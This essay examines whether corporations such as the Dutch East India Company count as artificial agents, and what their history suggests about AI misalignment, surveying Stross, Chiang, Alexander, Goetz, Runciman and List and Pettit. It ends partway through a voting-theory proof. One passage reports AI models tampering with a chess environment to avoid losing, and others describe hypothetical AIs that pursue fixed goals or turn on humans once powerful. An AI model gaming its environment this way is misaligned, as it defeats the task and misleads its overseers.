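# Corporations as early artificial agents: the Dutch East India Company as a precedent for AI misalignment

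## What does it mean to call a corporation an artificial agent?

A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a person, so it can own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think that large corporations are also artificial agents, built by people long before computers and pursuing goals that their builders do not fully control. If they are right, we might learn something from four centuries of company history about what AI systems will do when their goals differ from human interests.

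The Dutch East India Company (Vereenigde Oostindische Compagnie, or VOC) is a recurring example in this argument. It traded between the Dutch Republic and Asia from 1602 until the end of 1799, under a charter from the States General, the Republic's assembly, that gave it a monopoly. Fair Observer's *Corporate power from armies and cannons to AI* describes how the Dutch and English trading companies kept their own armies and fleets, governed territory and waged war. According to *The Emergence of the Corporate Form* (2017), the VOC was also the first business corporation with permanent capital, meaning money that investors could not withdraw.

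The VOC combined a new legal form with a record of conquest, and in June 2026 two public figures drew opposite lessons from it. Javier Milei, the president of Argentina, cited the company in the Financial Times as a precedent for a "non-human corporation". Mint's *Javier Milei's proposal of an AI-run company with no humans involved* explains that AI would own and operate such a company, and human shareholders would be optional. In an essay published in Italian as Internazionale's *Se l’intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende* (2026), the historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that the worst consequences of the Dutch invention fell on Jayakarta, the port that the VOC burned down in 1619 to build its own city of Batavia.

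### A thermostat, a chess program and a firm

An agent is a system that forms representations of the world, has goals, and acts on its representations to reach those goals. The philosopher List (2021) sets out these three conditions in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, with the example of wanting tea, believing there is some in the kitchen, and going there. None of these conditions requires a body or a conscious mind, so machines and organisations are at least candidates for agency.

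| | Thermostat | Chess program | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | A sensor reading that tracks the temperature of the room | The position on the board and the positions that could follow | Accounts, reports, databases, and what the staff know |
| Goal | The set temperature | Checkmate, or a score that stands in for it | Usually profit |
| Action | Switches the boiler on or off | Plays a move | Hires, buys, sells, signs contracts, sues |

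Read literally, the three conditions make the thermostat an agent, which seems wrong to most people. A common fix is to consider how useful it is to describe something as pursuing goals. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call an entity an agent whenever that description is useful, and they accept that this leaves no sharp threshold. The description adds almost nothing for a thermostat, because "below the set temperature, the boiler goes on" already covers the whole mechanism. It is far more useful for a chess program. Nobody predicts the next move by tracing electrical states through a processor, but anyone who knows the game can guess that the program will take an undefended queen.

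The firm resembles the chess program in this respect. An economist who assumes that a firm seeks profit can often say how it will respond to a new tax without knowing who sits on the board. List even suggests that a profit-maximising firm fits the economists' model of the rational, self-interested actor better than any human being does. (He treats this kind of predictability as good evidence of agency, though, and not as what agency consists in.)

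A firm has more ways to pursue its goal than a chess program does. Behaviour is goal-directed to the extent that the system finds another way to reach its goal when one is blocked. A thermostat can only flip a switch, and a chess program can only make legal moves. A firm that faces a new tax can raise prices, cut wages, move abroad, lobby for repeal or break the law. Recent AI systems are closer to the firm than to the old chess program in this respect. Harari cites a Palisade Research study in which models from OpenAI and DeepSeek played against a strong chess engine and, when they were losing, often tampered with the game environment to change the result.

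### What the law puts into a corporation

*Foundations of Corporate Law* (Armour, Hansmann and colleagues, 2017) finds that business corporations in all market economies share the same few legal features. For example, an investor might put 1,000 guilders into a modern-style company that sends ships to Asia.

Legal personality means that the company, rather than the shareholder, owns the ships. Her personal creditors cannot seize them, and the merchants who supplied the voyage have first claim on them. Permanent capital means that she cannot ask for her 1,000 guilders back. If she could, one nervous shareholder, or one shareholder's creditor, might force the sale of a ship before it had sailed. But her shares are transferable, so she can sell her stake to somebody else without disrupting the company. Limited liability caps her loss at 1,000 guilders, even if the whole fleet sinks and the company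 owes a fortune. Armour and colleagues think the case for this cap is strong against lenders and suppliers, who can adjust their terms, and much weaker against strangers whom the company injures.

A shareholder does not decide where the ships go, because a corporation's managers are separate from its owners. Shareholders elect a board, the board hires and supervises the officers, and only the most fundamental decisions go back to the shareholders for a vote.

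Armour and colleagues add one more feature, investor ownership, under which votes and profits normally go to people in proportion to the capital they put in. Investor ownership makes profit the usual goal, but it is a design choice. Cooperatives use much of the same legal machinery to serve their producers or customers, and some newer kinds of company bind themselves to a social objective alongside profit. Insofar as lawmakers allow corporations because they expect them to make society richer, profit is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for a purpose that is harder to measure.

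Together, these features let a corporation outlast every person in it. Its owners may all change while the money stays, and the people who make the decisions need not be those who supplied the funds. The VOC did not have all these features at its founding. An earlier version of *The Emergence of the Corporate Form* dates the locking-in of capital to 1612, when the state overrode the shareholders' rights, and general limited liability to 1623. *The Formative Years of the Modern Corporation* (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker, 2013) likewise attributes the company's form to "piecemeal engineering" more than to foresight. On this chronology, Milei dates limited liability about twenty years too early by crediting it to the VOC's founding.

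A corporation's legal personality does not show that it is an agent. Legal systems have granted a form of personhood to rivers, as *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) points out, but rivers do not form plans. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) separates the capacity to hold rights and duties from the capacity to change them through one's own acts. A newborn child, for example, has rights but cannot make a contract. A chess program has goals (in the sense above) but no legal standing. In the English case of Salomon v Salomon, Lord Macnaghten held that a company is "at law a different person altogether" from its founding subscribers (quoted in Oxford Law Blogs' *Artificial Persons in the AI Age*, 2024). He was settling who owed what to whom, not attributing beliefs to a company.

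### Misaligned with whom?

Economists use the word "agent" in a narrower sense, for someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. The principal–agent problem is the difficulty of getting an agent to serve your interests when you cannot observe or specify everything they do. The investor with her 1,000 guilders has this problem badly, because a captain in a port months away may trade on his own account and she will probably never find out.

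Korinek and Balwit point out that a principal delegates because the agent has more skill, knowledge or time. The agent needs enough freedom to use these advantages, but can do damage with that freedom if its goals differ from the principal's. A corporation contains several principal-agent relationships. Armour and colleagues identify three standing conflicts: between managers and shareholders, between controlling shareholders and the rest, and between shareholders and the company's creditors and employees.

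The problem is somewhat different with AI. Economists generally take an employee's goals as given and look for incentives that will change the employee's conduct, but AI developers have to give a system its goals. Korinek and Balwit identify three ways this can go wrong: the principal may not know what she wants, she may convey it badly, or the system may receive the right goal but turn it into the wrong actions.

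Misalignment is a gap between the goals an agent acts on and the goals of the people who made it or whom it affects. Korinek and Balwit call a system directly aligned if its goals are consistent with those of its operator, and socially aligned if they are consistent with the broader goals of society, including the welfare of everybody the system affects. In one of their examples, Ted builds a program to screen job applicants and leaves out race to avoid bias, but the program infers race from names and addresses and discriminates anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment, because the program does not do what Ted wanted. In the other, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, learns that it is polarising the country, and leaves it running. The system does what Mark wanted but harms society, so the failure is one of social alignment.

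A claim that the VOC was misaligned needs to specify whose interests it was misaligned with. Fair Observer describes the chartered companies as tools of their states' imperial policies. If that is right, the VOC may have served its directors, its shareholders and the States General rather well when it burned Jayakarta, and been misaligned only with the people who lived there. If instead its officers in Asia defied their instructions, those officers were also misaligned with the directors. The two problems need different remedies. Tighter supervision from Amsterdam might prevent disobedience, but it would not protect a town that the directors wanted destroyed.

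### Illustration, classification, evidence

People who call corporations artificial agents, or say they are already a kind of AI, may be making any of three claims. An argument that supports one claim does not necessarily support the others.

Sometimes the comparison is an illustration that uses something familiar to help people picture AI. AISafety.info, which publishes introductory articles on AI risk, uses corporations to explain superintelligence, a system that would far exceed the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. It uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's three types of superintelligence, which are based on speed, large numbers working together, and quality of thought. Corporations come closest to the second, collective type, since they can design every part of a smartphone at once. They fall short on speed, because no number of employees can play great chess at one second per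 move, and on quality, because ten thousand average physicists would probably not have come up with general relativity. Such an illustration proves nothing about AI, but it can be useful even if corporations are not agents in any strict sense, as long as it is apt and doesn't mislead people on the point at issue.

Others classify corporations as literally artificial agents. List holds that group agents (organised collectives that are agents in their own right) can count as special cases of AI systems that run on social instead of electronic hardware. The computer scientist Kuipers (2012) reaches a similar view in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures* by applying a standard AI textbook's definition of an agent to companies. The bluntest version is indi.ca's personal essay *Corporations Are Already AI*, which counts the VOC among the first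 powerful AIs. This view needs a defensible definition of an agent and facts about how companies reach decisions. The difficulty is whether the company itself or only its members can meet the definition. Fourie recounts the philosopher Manuel Velasquez's objection that actions always originate in the members.

Showing that corporations are agents would not be enough to justify using them to predict how AI systems will behave. A chess program and a firm may both be agents, but no one would study a chess program to forecast what a firm will do.

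Such forecasts use the record of corporations as evidence of how AI systems will behave. The blogger act65 (2025), in *Future AI Overlords vs. Present Corporate Greed*, calls the failure to align corporations with the public good a "live demonstration" that humanity cannot solve alignment problems. This use of the comparison needs the most support. It requires identifying the mechanism that made companies behave as they did and showing that the same mechanism operates in AI systems. It also requires a fair sample of companies, including dull and harmless ones as well as the VOC.

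Kuipers classifies corporations as artificial agents but does not predict that AI will behave like them. He argues that corporations have a drive to survive because they compete in a world of Darwinian selection, whereas people design robots, which may or may not have such a drive. The VOC's history could bear on AI even if Velasquez is right and the company was only a great many people following rules, with no mind of its own. It would still be a long record of what people did when they held delegated power, a profit target and loose supervision.

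### Three conclusions from one comparison

Harari and Brakel infer from the danger of corporations that AI is dangerous too. Brakel, of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that legal personhood for AI would repeat the corporate experiment "under far more dangerous conditions", because the VOC could move only as fast as its human officers, while an AI system can make thousands of copies of itself. This conclusion depends on the evidence reading, since it holds only if the corporate record carries over to AI and the differences between companies and AI make matters worse.

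A rival conclusion is that corporations are the real danger. Kuipers opened his 2012 paper by calling the risk of a robot takeover "very small" and then turned to the companies that, in his view, already own and control much of the world. A bad corporate record would support the claim that corporations are dangerous, but corporate history can't show how dangerous AI is. Kuipers estimated that risk long before today's AI systems existed.

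The third conclusion is that AI is manageable because corporations were. La Nación's *Milei, Harari y las ficciones que construyeron el mundo*, an opinion piece on the Argentine exchange, contends that the VOC burned Jayakarta because it operated in an imperial world that predated the modern state, and that societies have since built a legal order that can contain such companies. The legal history *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History* suggests, more calmly, that putting AI in charge of corporations is a smaller step than it looks, because corporations have been separate from human beings since the seventeenth century. This conclusion depends on the evidence reading as much as Harari's does, and it also requires showing that the restraints carry over to AI along with the behaviour. Harari doubts that they do, because executives fear prison and an AI would not.

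## Who compared corporations with AI, and what did each want to show?

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes called the state an "artificial man", bigger and stronger than a natural one, with sovereignty as its soul and officials as its joints. People build it to protect themselves, and Hobbes wanted to persuade them to obey it. He liked corporations much less and compared them to worms in a man's entrails, because a state with too many of them contains rivals to its own power.

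In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), treated armies, corporations and government offices as machines made of people. He thought that if an organisation uses its staff purely as cogs, it makes little difference that they are flesh and blood. He meant this as a warning that a machine, whether made of people or metal, will give us bad answers if we delegate decisions to it without working out what to ask for.

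In *Machines Bureaucracies and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Danzig proposes that markets, bureaucracies and computers all reduce reality to narrow inputs (prices, entries on forms, bits) and then look for patterns in those inputs. For example, if a benefits form has a box for income but none for a sick parent, a clerk or a program reading it will treat two families with the same income alike, even if only one has a sick parent. Danzig hopes that long experience with markets and bureaucracies will help us predict how machine intelligence behaves and decide what to do about it.

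### Unfriendly AI with human parts

In a 2010 blog post, the British science-fiction writer Charlie Stross compared the rise of corporations to an alien invasion and complained that the world now serves these "non-human entities with non-human goals". He said chief executives can live very well under the invaders as long as they don't act against the corporations that pay them. Futurismic's *Aliens among us* (2010) quotes the post at length.

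Phil Goetz's *The UFAI among us* compares corporations with AI directly. It was posted on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. "UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours. Goetz asks readers to imagine an AI that uses people as components, each doing part of a larger task. He asks whether they would fear it less than a computer, or expect its goals to stay closer to those of its members. He then tells them that they probably belong to one already, because they work for a corporation.

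Goetz was mainly interested in where values come from. He says corporations seek loyalty, alliances, status, resources, independence and power, much as people do, although they have different needs and no bodies. He infers that these values are a predictable response to competition at a certain level of intelligence, rather than an accident of human biology. If so, AI systems in a competitive environment might start out with similar values. But Goetz added in the discussion below the post that a corporation with human-like values might still treat humans the way humans treat cattle.

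Another explanation is that corporations resemble people because people run them. Goetz responds with an imaginary Apple employee called Joe, who wants to get rich. If Joe simply passed his values on to the company, Apple would try to make Joe rich. Instead, Apple tries to enrich itself, so it seems to have a self-interest of its own. One commenter objected that Apple's money belongs to its shareholders, and another that if the founders had wanted cheese, the company would want cheese too.

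The commenters explain the profit motive more simply, since investor ownership already gives a company that goal by design. Their account explains the pursuit of alliances and power less easily, because no founder needs to ask for these. But they are instrumental goals, useful for almost any purpose, so one would expect any capable agent to pursue them, whether or not it had undergone anything like evolution. Goetz also conceded that he chose the term UFAI "more for emotional impact than out of belief in its accuracy".

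AISafety.info applies Bostrom's concept of collective superintelligence to corporations. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines it as many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. No existing firm can meet that definition, because it requires performance far beyond anything that exists. Bostrom was describing a possible future form of superintelligence.

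Quiet Babylon's 2013 post *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* claimed that something like the singularity had already arrived. It starts from a story in which people press a button whenever an AI answers correctly. The AI's goal is to get button presses, so it behaves well until it is powerful enough to kill everyone and press the button itself. The post suggests that profit may have worked in a similar way. For a long time, companies profited most by selling people things that improved their lives, but then they became powerful enough to reshape the planet instead. If so, we can infer little from a weak agent's good behaviour about what it will do when it is strong. But the post, which is in its own words "hastily thrown together", offers no evidence that companies went through such a turning point.

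### Stross and "slow AI"

Stross (2018), in *Dude, you broke the future!*, dates the invention of artificial intelligence to some time between 1553 and 1844. By AI he means "the very old, very slow AIs we call corporations", and the later date is when Britain let anybody register a company for a fee. He gave the text as a keynote at the Chaos Communication Congress, a gathering of hackers in Leipzig, in December 2017, where he read out a definition of the corporation from the 1790s and asked the audience whether it sounded like a piece of software.

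His argument uses the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI with the single fixed goal of making paperclips, which would turn all the metal in the solar system into paperclips if it could. He compares the paperclips to revenue. Companies have different stated goals, such as making electric cars or selling life insurance, but they all have to bring in money or they will go bankrupt or be taken over by a rival.

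Stross also calls revenue an instrumental goal, as vital to a company as breathing is to a mammal. This doesn't fit very well with the paperclip maximiser comparison. A maximiser pursues paperclips for their own sake and never has enough, whereas mammals don't try to breathe as much air as possible. How much damage we should expect depends on which description is right. Stross softens the claim later in the talk, saying that real corporations have several agendas at once, including the wishes of whoever is in charge.

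Stross's longest example is the car. Mass motoring needs oil, roads, fuel stations and favourable laws, and the industries involved lobby for them. He thinks these industries together begin to look like a maximiser, with about one and a quarter million road deaths a year as a side effect, though he doesn't think the car industry alone is one. He also credits regulation with making cars much safer, through seat belts and crumple zones.

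Stross bases his forecast on the failures of regulation. He argues that regulation fails when people from an industry end up running its regulator, and when technology changes faster than the law. The European Union didn't require websites to warn users about cookies until 2011, by which time companies had other ways of tracking people. The European Court of Justice ruled that Uber was a taxi service eight years after the company was founded. Stross reasons that if regulators can't keep up with companies, they have little chance of keeping up with companies that use AI.

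The dangers he lists are propaganda aimed at individual voters, convincing fake video, apps that use AI to become more addictive, and an app that directs mobs to their victims. He did not expect human-like, self-directed AI any time soon, and compared the AI tools of 2017 to human intelligence as one might compare a Boeing 737 to a seagull. He treats the history of corporations mostly as evidence about what companies will do *with* AI. The mob app is his weakest example. As one of his readers objected, somebody who builds an app to reward mob violence has to want the violence, and ordinary malice explains that better than a drive for revenue does.

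O'Reilly's *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* cites Stross to argue that people already have an alignment problem, because they have told companies to increase profits and shareholder value above all else.

### Chiang on what executives are afraid of

Stross was halfway through writing his talk when he found a similar essay by another science-fiction writer, Ted Chiang. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) starts from a story Elon Musk told about an AI that is assigned to pick strawberries and destroys civilisation to turn the whole planet into strawberry fields. BuzzFeed published the essay on 18 December, according to New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022).

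Chiang used to find it odd that such an AI could outwit humanity but lacked what he calls insight, the ability to ask itself whether its plan was a good idea. Then he realised that corporations lack it too. Their leaders presumably have insight, but under capitalism they aren't rewarded for using it, and they learn to replace their own judgement of what is good with whatever the market decides. The imaginary AI also has no external controls, and Chiang thinks the same was true of internet companies, which governments had barely regulated.

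Chiang concludes from these likenesses that technology billionaires imagine a superintelligent AI would stop at nothing because that is how they ran their own companies. He rejects the more cynical theory that they talk about killer AI to distract the public. If that were true, he argues, Mark Zuckerberg would have been sounding the alarm, but Zuckerberg was rather relaxed. Chiang thinks the fears are probably sincere but denies that this makes the threat real, and says he worries far more about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. He wants companies to rethink how they practise capitalism, without giving it up.

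Boing Boing reported at the time that Stross and Chiang both thought executives were projecting fears about their companies onto computers. Chiang makes this his main point, while Stross touches on it only briefly, when he calls Musk's alarm about AI "curiously mirror-blind".

### Alexander's reply

In January 2018 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He agrees with much of the comparison. Evolution optimises for reproduction, capitalism for money and politics for electability, and a superintelligent AI would optimise for whatever goal it had. These are all non-human optimisers, so they should be alike in some ways.

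Alexander argues that an optimiser can know what people value without pursuing it. The people who make up Facebook know that its users enjoy real friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He expects a future superintelligence to be in much the same position.

He rejects the step from "AI would resemble a corporation" to "fear of AI is really fear of corporations". He compares it to noticing that a fusion power plant resembles a star and concluding that nobody will ever build such a plant. If two things work the same way, the existence of one is a reason to take the other more seriously.

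Alexander is also suspicious of explaining beliefs as projection. He describes therapists who hear a woman say that her husband hates their children, decide that she secretly hates them herself, and are then shocked to learn that the husband is abusing them. To show how easily anyone can find resemblances between people and what they describe, he "explains" black holes as a projection by star physicists, who suck up all the funding around them.

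Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed Chiang's point. One of them, komponisto, took Chiang to be saying that capitalism is dangerous for the reasons billionaires think AI is dangerous, which is not an argument that AI is safe. This fairly describes most of the essay. But Chiang also suggests that fears of AI reflect a failure of imagination rather than a real threat, and Alexander is right that comparing corporations with AI can't support that.

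### Does it matter why they are afraid?

Suppose that Chiang is right about the billionaires' motives. How much should this change anyone's estimate of the danger? Bayes' rule gives the answer, with D for "AI is dangerous" and W for "technology executives warn about it":

odds of D after hearing W = odds of D before × P(W | D) / P(W | not D)

If executives project their own ruthlessness onto AI, they will issue warnings whether or not AI is dangerous. The two probabilities on the right are then equal, so their ratio is 1 and the warnings are not evidence either way. Someone who put the danger at 10% before hearing Musk should still put it at 10% afterwards. The warnings would be evidence of safety only if executives were *more* likely to give them when AI is safe, and Chiang offers no reason to believe that.

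If the claim about motives is true, it is a good reason to ignore Musk's opinion, but it is irrelevant to anyone else's argument. Alexander traces the theory to Bostrom, at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky rather than to Silicon Valley's executives. He notes that the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before those executives did.

Chiang's essay also discusses AI itself. He says superintelligence is such a vague idea that it could take almost any form, including a mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems. Alexander's commenters replied that a harmless mathematician would not prevent somebody else from building a dangerous system. That is true, but it shows only that a dangerous AI is possible. To say how likely one is, we need to know what kinds of goals AI developers' methods tend to produce, which neither Chiang's essay nor Alexander's reply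 discusses.

Chiang also thinks a truly intelligent AI ought to have the insight to see that covering the planet in strawberry fields is in nobody's interest, including its own. But if the AI's only goal is strawberries, the fields serve that goal, and reflection would not change that. Chiang's own account of corporations also weakens his argument. He says companies are full of people with insight but do harm anyway because of their incentives, so it is hard to see why insight should be enough to restrain an AI.

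Chiang later made a broader claim, telling the journalist Ezra Klein that most fears about technology are really fears about how capitalism will use it, according to University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) tries to sort the fears one by one. It classes flattery and false confidence in AI models as technological problems, and attributes energy costs, environmental damage and the use of publishers' content to capitalist incentives. The boundary is not very clear, because developers choose to train models that please their users, which is good business. Still, sorting the problems is more useful than Chiang's blanket statement, because a different owner would not necessarily fix a model's false confidence.

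### Runciman's first singularity

In *The Handover* (2023), the political scientist David Runciman treats both states and corporations as superhuman artificial agents. He argues that people have been building such agents since the seventeenth century, and that they have already transformed human life once. He calls this transformation the First Singularity, borrowing the futurists' word for a moment when machines change what it is to be human.

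Runciman thinks modern states and corporations are machine-like because people can copy them. Ancient Rome was powerful and long-lived, but nobody could easily reproduce it elsewhere. The modern blueprint works with very different people in very different places, as the success of both Denmark and South Korea suggests. In his account, economic growth took off and life expectancy more than doubled as a result, but the same organisations were also responsible for world wars, colonial exploitation and environmental damage.

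Most of the writers above look for similarities between corporations and AI. Runciman adds that states and corporations built AI. It arrives in a world that they dominate, and they will compete to control it. He therefore thinks our future depends on how states, corporations and AI deal with one another, and they might cooperate and leave people out. According to Kirkus Reviews, he doubts that AI could master the world without guidance from corporations and governments. The best outcome he can see, according to the review excerpted in Slashdot's *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines*, is a "narrow corridor" in which the artificial agents keep each other in balance.

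### When the VOC entered the argument

These writers made their comparisons without relying on the Dutch East India Company (VOC). Goetz wrote about Apple, Chiang about Facebook and Uber, and Stross about Musk's companies. The VOC falls within the period Stross covers, 1553 to 1844, but he doesn't name it, and he lists "trade empires in the age of sail and gunpowder" among the things he has skipped. Runciman dates the history of the modern corporation to the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, which would make the VOC a forerunner at most.

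The Sri Lankan writer Indrajit Samarajiva focuses on the VOC in an essay on indi.ca. The essay seems to date from 2020, since it describes share prices soaring while Americans were dying and out of work. He writes that his country "was colonized by AI, 400 years ago", by which he means that corporations colonised it, not men or nations. He says the VOC was as real and as cruel to the people it ruled as Queen Victoria would be later.

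Samarajiva's evidence that the company was an agent is mixed. Eighteenth-century artists painted and engraved the VOC as a queen on a throne, receiving gifts, and he calls this the best way to picture what it was. But Dutch artists also personified cities and provinces as women, so the pictures are better evidence of an allegorical convention than of agency. He also argues that a corporation must be an artificial intelligence because it is an artificial person and we assume people are intelligent. But being a legal person does not make a corporation intelligent, since some rivers are legal persons too.

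Samarajiva's claim that corporations perceive, process and act on more information than any human being is more defensible. He anticipates the objection that employees do all the perceiving, and answers that human beings worked as "computers" long before the machines existed, including the women who calculated the paths of early American space flights. This shows that an AI could have human parts, but not whether the VOC's thousands of employees together formed one, and the paintings don't show that either.

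The choice of the VOC changes whose interests count. Chiang and Stross write mostly about customers, voters and workers, who have some say over companies through markets and elections. The people the VOC ruled had no vote and no shares, and many could not refuse to trade. Their position is closer to what people who worry about superintelligence have in mind, in which a much more powerful agent doesn't need our consent.

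But writers on AI risk can make that point without using a company as the example. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses the Normans and the European states that divided up Africa as models of how a superintelligence might treat humanity. If only a large gap in power matters, any conqueror would do as an example. The VOC is a useful precedent only if being a company affected what it did. Brakel's and Harari's arguments also depend on this.

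### Recent versions, and how the authors sort

A recent LessWrong post makes the argument more modestly than most earlier versions. It describes large companies as a kind of early superintelligence, since hundreds or thousands of people working together can do more than any one person. Most people in these companies want to treat others well, yet Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests and tobacco companies denied that smoking was harmful. These examples are meant to prove that a system can be smarter than any individual without being kind. The post's author calls the argument hand-wavy, relies mainly on more technical reasons for the same conclusion, and recommends this one for explaining AI risk to relatives.

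The post's argument works better as a proof, within limits. A single counterexample refutes the belief that any sufficiently intelligent system will be benevolent, whether or not the sample of companies is fair. But the author also wants to show that AI will be misaligned *by default*, and a handful of scandals can't establish what is normal even for companies. The author accepts that companies may be aligned with their boards of directors, but replies that an AI aligned with only a few people would also be bad for everybody else. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, that is a failure of social rather than direct alignment.

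*Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers* (2025), which draws on Stross, is even more cautious. It defends saying that corporations "want" things as an imperfect metaphor that people use for complex systems because they lack better words.

The authors fall roughly into three groups, depending on whether they use the comparison as an illustration, a classification or evidence. Several belong to more than one group.

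| Author | Use of the comparison | Intended conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | Illustration | Subjects should obey the state that protects them |
| Wiener | Classification | People should know what they want before they delegate to any machine |
| Danzig | Classification and evidence | Experience with markets and bureaucracies can guide policy on AI |
| Goetz | Classification and evidence | Competition, more than biology, determines what an agent values |
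| Bostrom | Classification | A superintelligence could consist of many smaller minds |
| Stross | Classification and evidence | Laws that failed to restrain companies will not restrain their use of AI |
| Chiang | Illustration | Technology companies need to learn restraint |
| Alexander | Classification | A likeness to corporations is no reason to dismiss the danger of AI |
| Runciman | Classification and evidence | The future depends on how states, corporations and AI interact |
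| Samarajiva | Classification | AI has ruled people for centuries |
| The LessWrong restatement | Illustration and evidence | Intelligence does not bring kindness with it |

Unlike the others who use the comparison as an illustration, Chiang uses imaginary AI to help readers see companies clearly. Among those who treat corporations as evidence, Goetz uses them to predict the values of AI systems, while Stross mostly predicts what companies will do once they own such systems. Stross's forecast could come true even if AI never acquires a goal of its own.

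## Can a corporation have a mind distinct from its members'?

Goetz's story about Joe and Apple didn't convince his readers that a company can have goals of its own, because Apple's shareholders also want Apple to be rich. A better example would be a company that holds a view its members reject, or pursues a goal that doesn't depend on what they want. Philosophers have argued about such cases since the 1970s, often to work out whether a company can deserve blame.

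### French and the internal decision structure

In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the philosopher Peter French argued that companies can be morally responsible for what they do. He thought an agent is responsible for an event if it caused the event and either intended it or intentionally did something else that directly led to it. Companies clearly cause things, but it is harder to see how they could intend anything, since they have no brains.

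French answered that a corporation has an internal decision structure. An organisation chart shows who holds which position and who answers to whom, and a set of rules determines which decisions count as the company's own. For example, if a shipping company's purchasing manager orders a ship in line with company policy and with the finance director's approval, the company has decided to buy it. If she promises on her own authority to buy a friend's ship, the decision is hers and not the company's.

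The company's reason for buying the ship may also differ from the personal reasons of everyone involved. The manager may want to impress her boss, and the finance director may expect to retire before the bill arrives. But if company policy is to replace ships after twenty years, the company is buying this one because the old one is twenty years old. French concluded that the structure combines the acts of individuals into an intention that belongs to the company.

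Real decisions often bypass the organisation chart, which is one problem for French's account. For example, a founder may decide something by phoning a subordinate, and somebody then writes the minutes to match. In such companies, French's structure is a better description of how people record decisions than of how they make them.

His rules might also determine only what we *call* the company's intention. A club could have a rule that whatever its treasurer wants counts as the club's wish, but this wouldn't give the club any wishes beyond the treasurer's. To answer this objection, we need a group whose views we can't simply infer from its members' views.

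### Three directors and two propositions

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) shows how ordinary voting can produce such a group. It starts from a problem legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges. When the judges vote on whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant broke it, and whether he is therefore liable, the three majority verdicts may be inconsistent.

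The same thing can happen on a board of directors. Let p be "demand for shipping will rise" and q be "we can borrow cheaply". The board will build a new ship only if both are true, so it needs a view on p, on q, and on "p and q".

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent. But if the board adopts the majority view on every question, it will believe that demand will rise, that it can borrow cheaply, and that these are not both true.

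This happens because the two majorities only partly overlap. A and B support p, A and C support q, and only A supports both. In general, if a share s of the members supports each of k premises, the share supporting all of them can be as low as ks − (k − 1), or zero if that number is negative. For two premises with two-thirds support each, the minimum is one-third. A majority is guaranteed to support both premises only if more than three-quarters of the members support each one.

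Suppose the board insists on a consistent view on all three questions. If it accepts both p and q, it overrules B and C, who reject the conjunction. If it accepts only p, it overrules A and C on q. If it accepts only q, it overrules A and B on p. If it rejects both, it overrules both of those majorities. So the board has to adopt at least one view that two of its three directors reject.

In what List and Pettit call the discursive dilemma, a group must choose between adopting its members' majority view on every question, which risks contradiction, and staying consistent, which sometimes means going against a majority.

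A group can reach a conclusion that none of its members holds. This matters because a sceptic might say that a board that accepts p, q and "p and q" has merely adopted director A's opinions. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers who own a company have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of them doubts a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but every premise has a majority of two to one. If they vote on the premises and accept the conclusion that follows, the company will buy the guard.

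The questions can come up at different meetings. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. Its members may dislike the cuts, but the party can reject them only by reconsidering its January or June vote, or by finding the money another way. A company with a published strategy and long-term contracts is in much the same position.

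### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit prove that a large class of voting rules can't solve the problem. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people whose agenda includes p, q, "p and q", and the negation of "p and q". It assumes that each person's judgements are complete (for every proposition on the agenda, she accepts either it or its negation), consistent (she never accepts both), and deductively closed (she accepts any proposition on the agenda that follows from others she accepts).

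An aggregation rule takes everyone's judgements and produces a set of judgements for the group. List and Pettit impose three conditions on it:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rational individual judgements.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if the members swap their sets of judgements with one another.
- Systematicity: the group's view on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

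The theorem states that no rule satisfying these conditions always gives the group judgements that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

On a board of three, anonymity and systematicity imply that whether the board accepts a proposition depends only on how many directors accept it. If one director accepts "p and q", the other two accept its negation, and the board has to accept exactly one of these. So the rule must either accept propositions with two supporters and reject those with one, or accept those with one and reject those with two.

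Suppose the board accepts any proposition that two members support. Given the votes in the table, it accepts p and it accepts q, so to be consistent it must also accept "p and q". But only one member supports "p and q", so the rule rejects it.

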